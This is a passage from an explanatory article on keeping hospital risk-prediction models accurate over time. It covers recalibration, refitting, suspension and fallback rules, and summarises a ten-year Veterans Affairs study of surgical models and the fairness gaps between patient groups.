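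Even this small change affects which patients trigger an alert. The predicted risk for a patient with a lactate of 2 mmol/L and a culture order drops from 16.8% to 8.7%, below the alert threshold of 15%. Among patients with a culture order, alerts now begin at a lactate of about 3.0 mmol/L instead of 1.8. Staff should hear about the change beforehand, or they may mistake the missing alerts for a fault.

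The next step is to adjust the slope as well. Take the earlier model that predicted 5% and 20% for two equal groups whose true rates were 10% and 15%. Its total was already right, so changing the intercept alone would have made it wrong. Both errors disappear with this correction:

corrected logit = −1.32 + 0.30 × original logit

The predicted risk of 5% becomes 10%, and the 20% becomes 15%. Any recalibration with a positive slope keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. If the predictions are too high only in part of the range, a flexible recalibration fits a curve instead of a straight line.

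Each of these corrections relies on recent outcomes, and can make predictions worse if there are too few of them. Suppose a hospital estimates a new intercept from 300 patients, 30 of whom had the outcome. Chance alone can move the estimated odds by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If the model's odds were only 1.2 times too high, the new predictions could easily be worse than the old ones. Otokiti and colleagues report that the usual advice with a small sample is to leave the model unchanged.

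### Refitting and suspending

Recalibration can't help when an input no longer indicates risk, as happened with the culture order once cultures became routine. The hospital then has to refit the model without that input, which means estimating the other weights again.

When recalibration isn't enough, a statistician can re-estimate the weight of one input, or add a new input and keep the rest, without starting over. Otokiti and colleagues favour updating an existing model over building another, because building a new one discards the information gained from the old model's patients. They count more than 80 published models for stroke prognosis alone, which leaves doctors unsure which to use.

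A full refit needs the most data and carries the most risk. Guan and colleagues warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model updated with new patients gets worse at cases it used to handle, such as rare conditions or small patient groups. Mixing old cases into the new training data can help, but old data can also make a model perform worse, as Guo and colleagues found in intensive care. A hospital therefore has to test the new version on recent patients, on rare conditions separately, and on patients left out of the refit. It also has to account for patients whom the old model's alerts helped, because their good outcomes can lead the new model to rate similar patients as low risk.

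Developers can update a model on a fixed schedule or when monitoring software raises an alarm. Twice a year, the American College of Surgeons retrains the model it uses to compare hospitals' results. A schedule is easy to organise, but the model can be wrong for months before the next update. Updating after an alarm shortens that wait but requires software that tracks outcomes continuously.

As a last resort, a hospital can suspend the model, as Michigan did with its sepsis alerts in 2020. This makes sense when the alerts are doing more harm than good and a repair will take weeks. Suspension is also the only response that doesn't require knowing why the model failed, so the hospital can suspend it before looking for the cause.

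### Three surgical models over ten years

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tested how well recalibration alone can maintain a model, using 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They fitted three random forests to data from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or get pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The inputs were based on those of a calculator that surgeons have used for over a decade. They then ran the models on operations from 2014 to 2023, once unchanged and once with updates.

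The calibration detector that Davis had presented in 2020 determined when to update. After each alarm, a statistical test identified the mildest adequate response from four options, which did not include refitting the model: no change, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, or a flexible curve.

| Model | First AUROC | Recalibrations | Calibration with updates | Accuracy with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
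| Death | 0.88 | 2 (2014, 2018) | stable | not restored |
| Readmission | 0.76 | 6 (two in 2014, 2017, 2018, two in 2020) | restored | restored |
| Pneumonia | 0.85 | 4 (2014, 2016, two in 2020) | stable | not restored |

Eight of the twelve recalibrations fell in 2014 or 2020. The pandemic explains the 2020 recalibrations well enough, since the rates of all three outcomes were unusual that year. Those in 2014 may not reflect decay. The pneumonia model already predicted too many cases on test data from 2013, when 92 cases occurred for every 100 expected (confidence interval 86 to 99), so its first update may have corrected a flaw it had from the start. The models needed few updates between these clusters. The mortality model went about four years without an update and then another five.

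Accuracy here means the share of patients the model puts on the right side of a fixed threshold. This is a strange target for rare outcomes, because a program that predicted survival for everyone would have been right for 99% of patients in 2013, while the mortality model was right for 78%. Recalibration can change this measure only by moving patients across the threshold.

Recalibrating the readmission model restored its accuracy but lowered its sensitivity below the original level. Readmissions had fallen from 9.3% of operations to 7.3%, and the unchanged model had become less accurate while catching a growing share of them, as one would expect if it flagged too many patients. A hospital that wanted to catch as many readmissions as possible might have preferred the uncorrected model, or lowered the threshold after the update.

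Davis and colleagues tested the models on old records, so no doctor saw or acted on these predictions. The study also can't show whether refitting would have restored the other two models' accuracy.

### Who benefits from an update

The same study tracked the gaps between groups of patients. Recalibration for the whole population sometimes narrowed these gaps, sometimes widened them and often left them unchanged.

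The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. Recalibration improved accuracy for both groups, but the new gap remained. Calibration, by contrast, stayed about equally good for the two groups until 2023.

The accuracy gap between men and women grew in all three models when they were left unchanged. Updating returned the gap to about its original size for readmission and slowed its growth for death. For pneumonia, updating had no detectable effect in the statistical test.

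The pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men and stayed the same for women, so the gap between them shrank. By that measure the model became fairer, without improving for either group. Recalibration then helped men more than women, and the gap widened again. A hospital that tracked only the gap would have thought the model was improving as it decayed, and that recalibration had made it worse.

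Men had 91% of the operations, so they dominate any overall check. Suppose women account for 10% of the expected cases, and 20% more women have the outcome than the model predicts. If the model is right for men, the overall observed-to-expected ratio is 1.02, which no chart would flag. Women need a separate chart, and it will be slow to show the problem because there are few women. Even with 1.7 million operations, the team had too few patients to study races other than Black and White. They call the work exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

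### When a rule can take over

A hospital that suspends a model can replace it with a simple, easily tested rule. Whether the rule is a good replacement depends first on why the model failed.

In the culture-ordering case, an alert at a lactate of 4 mmol/L or more is a reasonable stopgap, because it doesn't use culture orders and so the change in policy can't affect it. If the lactate feed has failed, the rule would stop producing alerts along with the model, and staff might believe they still had a working backup.

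The rule also has to be better than the decayed model, though not better than the model at its best. In the 15-month comparison in an emergency department, the five-input model would have had to lose over 70% of its correct alerts before the SIRS-derived rule caught more patients. The rule gave far fewer false alerts, however, which could justify switching on a ward where staff have stopped reading alerts. If a model still ranks patients well and only its predicted risks are off, resetting its intercept will usually serve patients better than switching to a rule.

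A fallback rule that nobody has used for three years may also have decayed. Its drug codes can go out of date, and the department it belongs to can disappear from the software, as happened in Oregon. So the hospital should run the rule on test patients before needing it, and use recent records to count the cases it would have caught and the alerts it would have produced.

Sometimes the best fallback is no alert. Where staff usually suspect sepsis before the patient meets the formal definition, as they did at Michigan, a weak rule mostly adds interruptions. Going without an alert is riskier in a hospital with fewer doctors on duty at night, so such a hospital has more reason to keep a tested rule ready.
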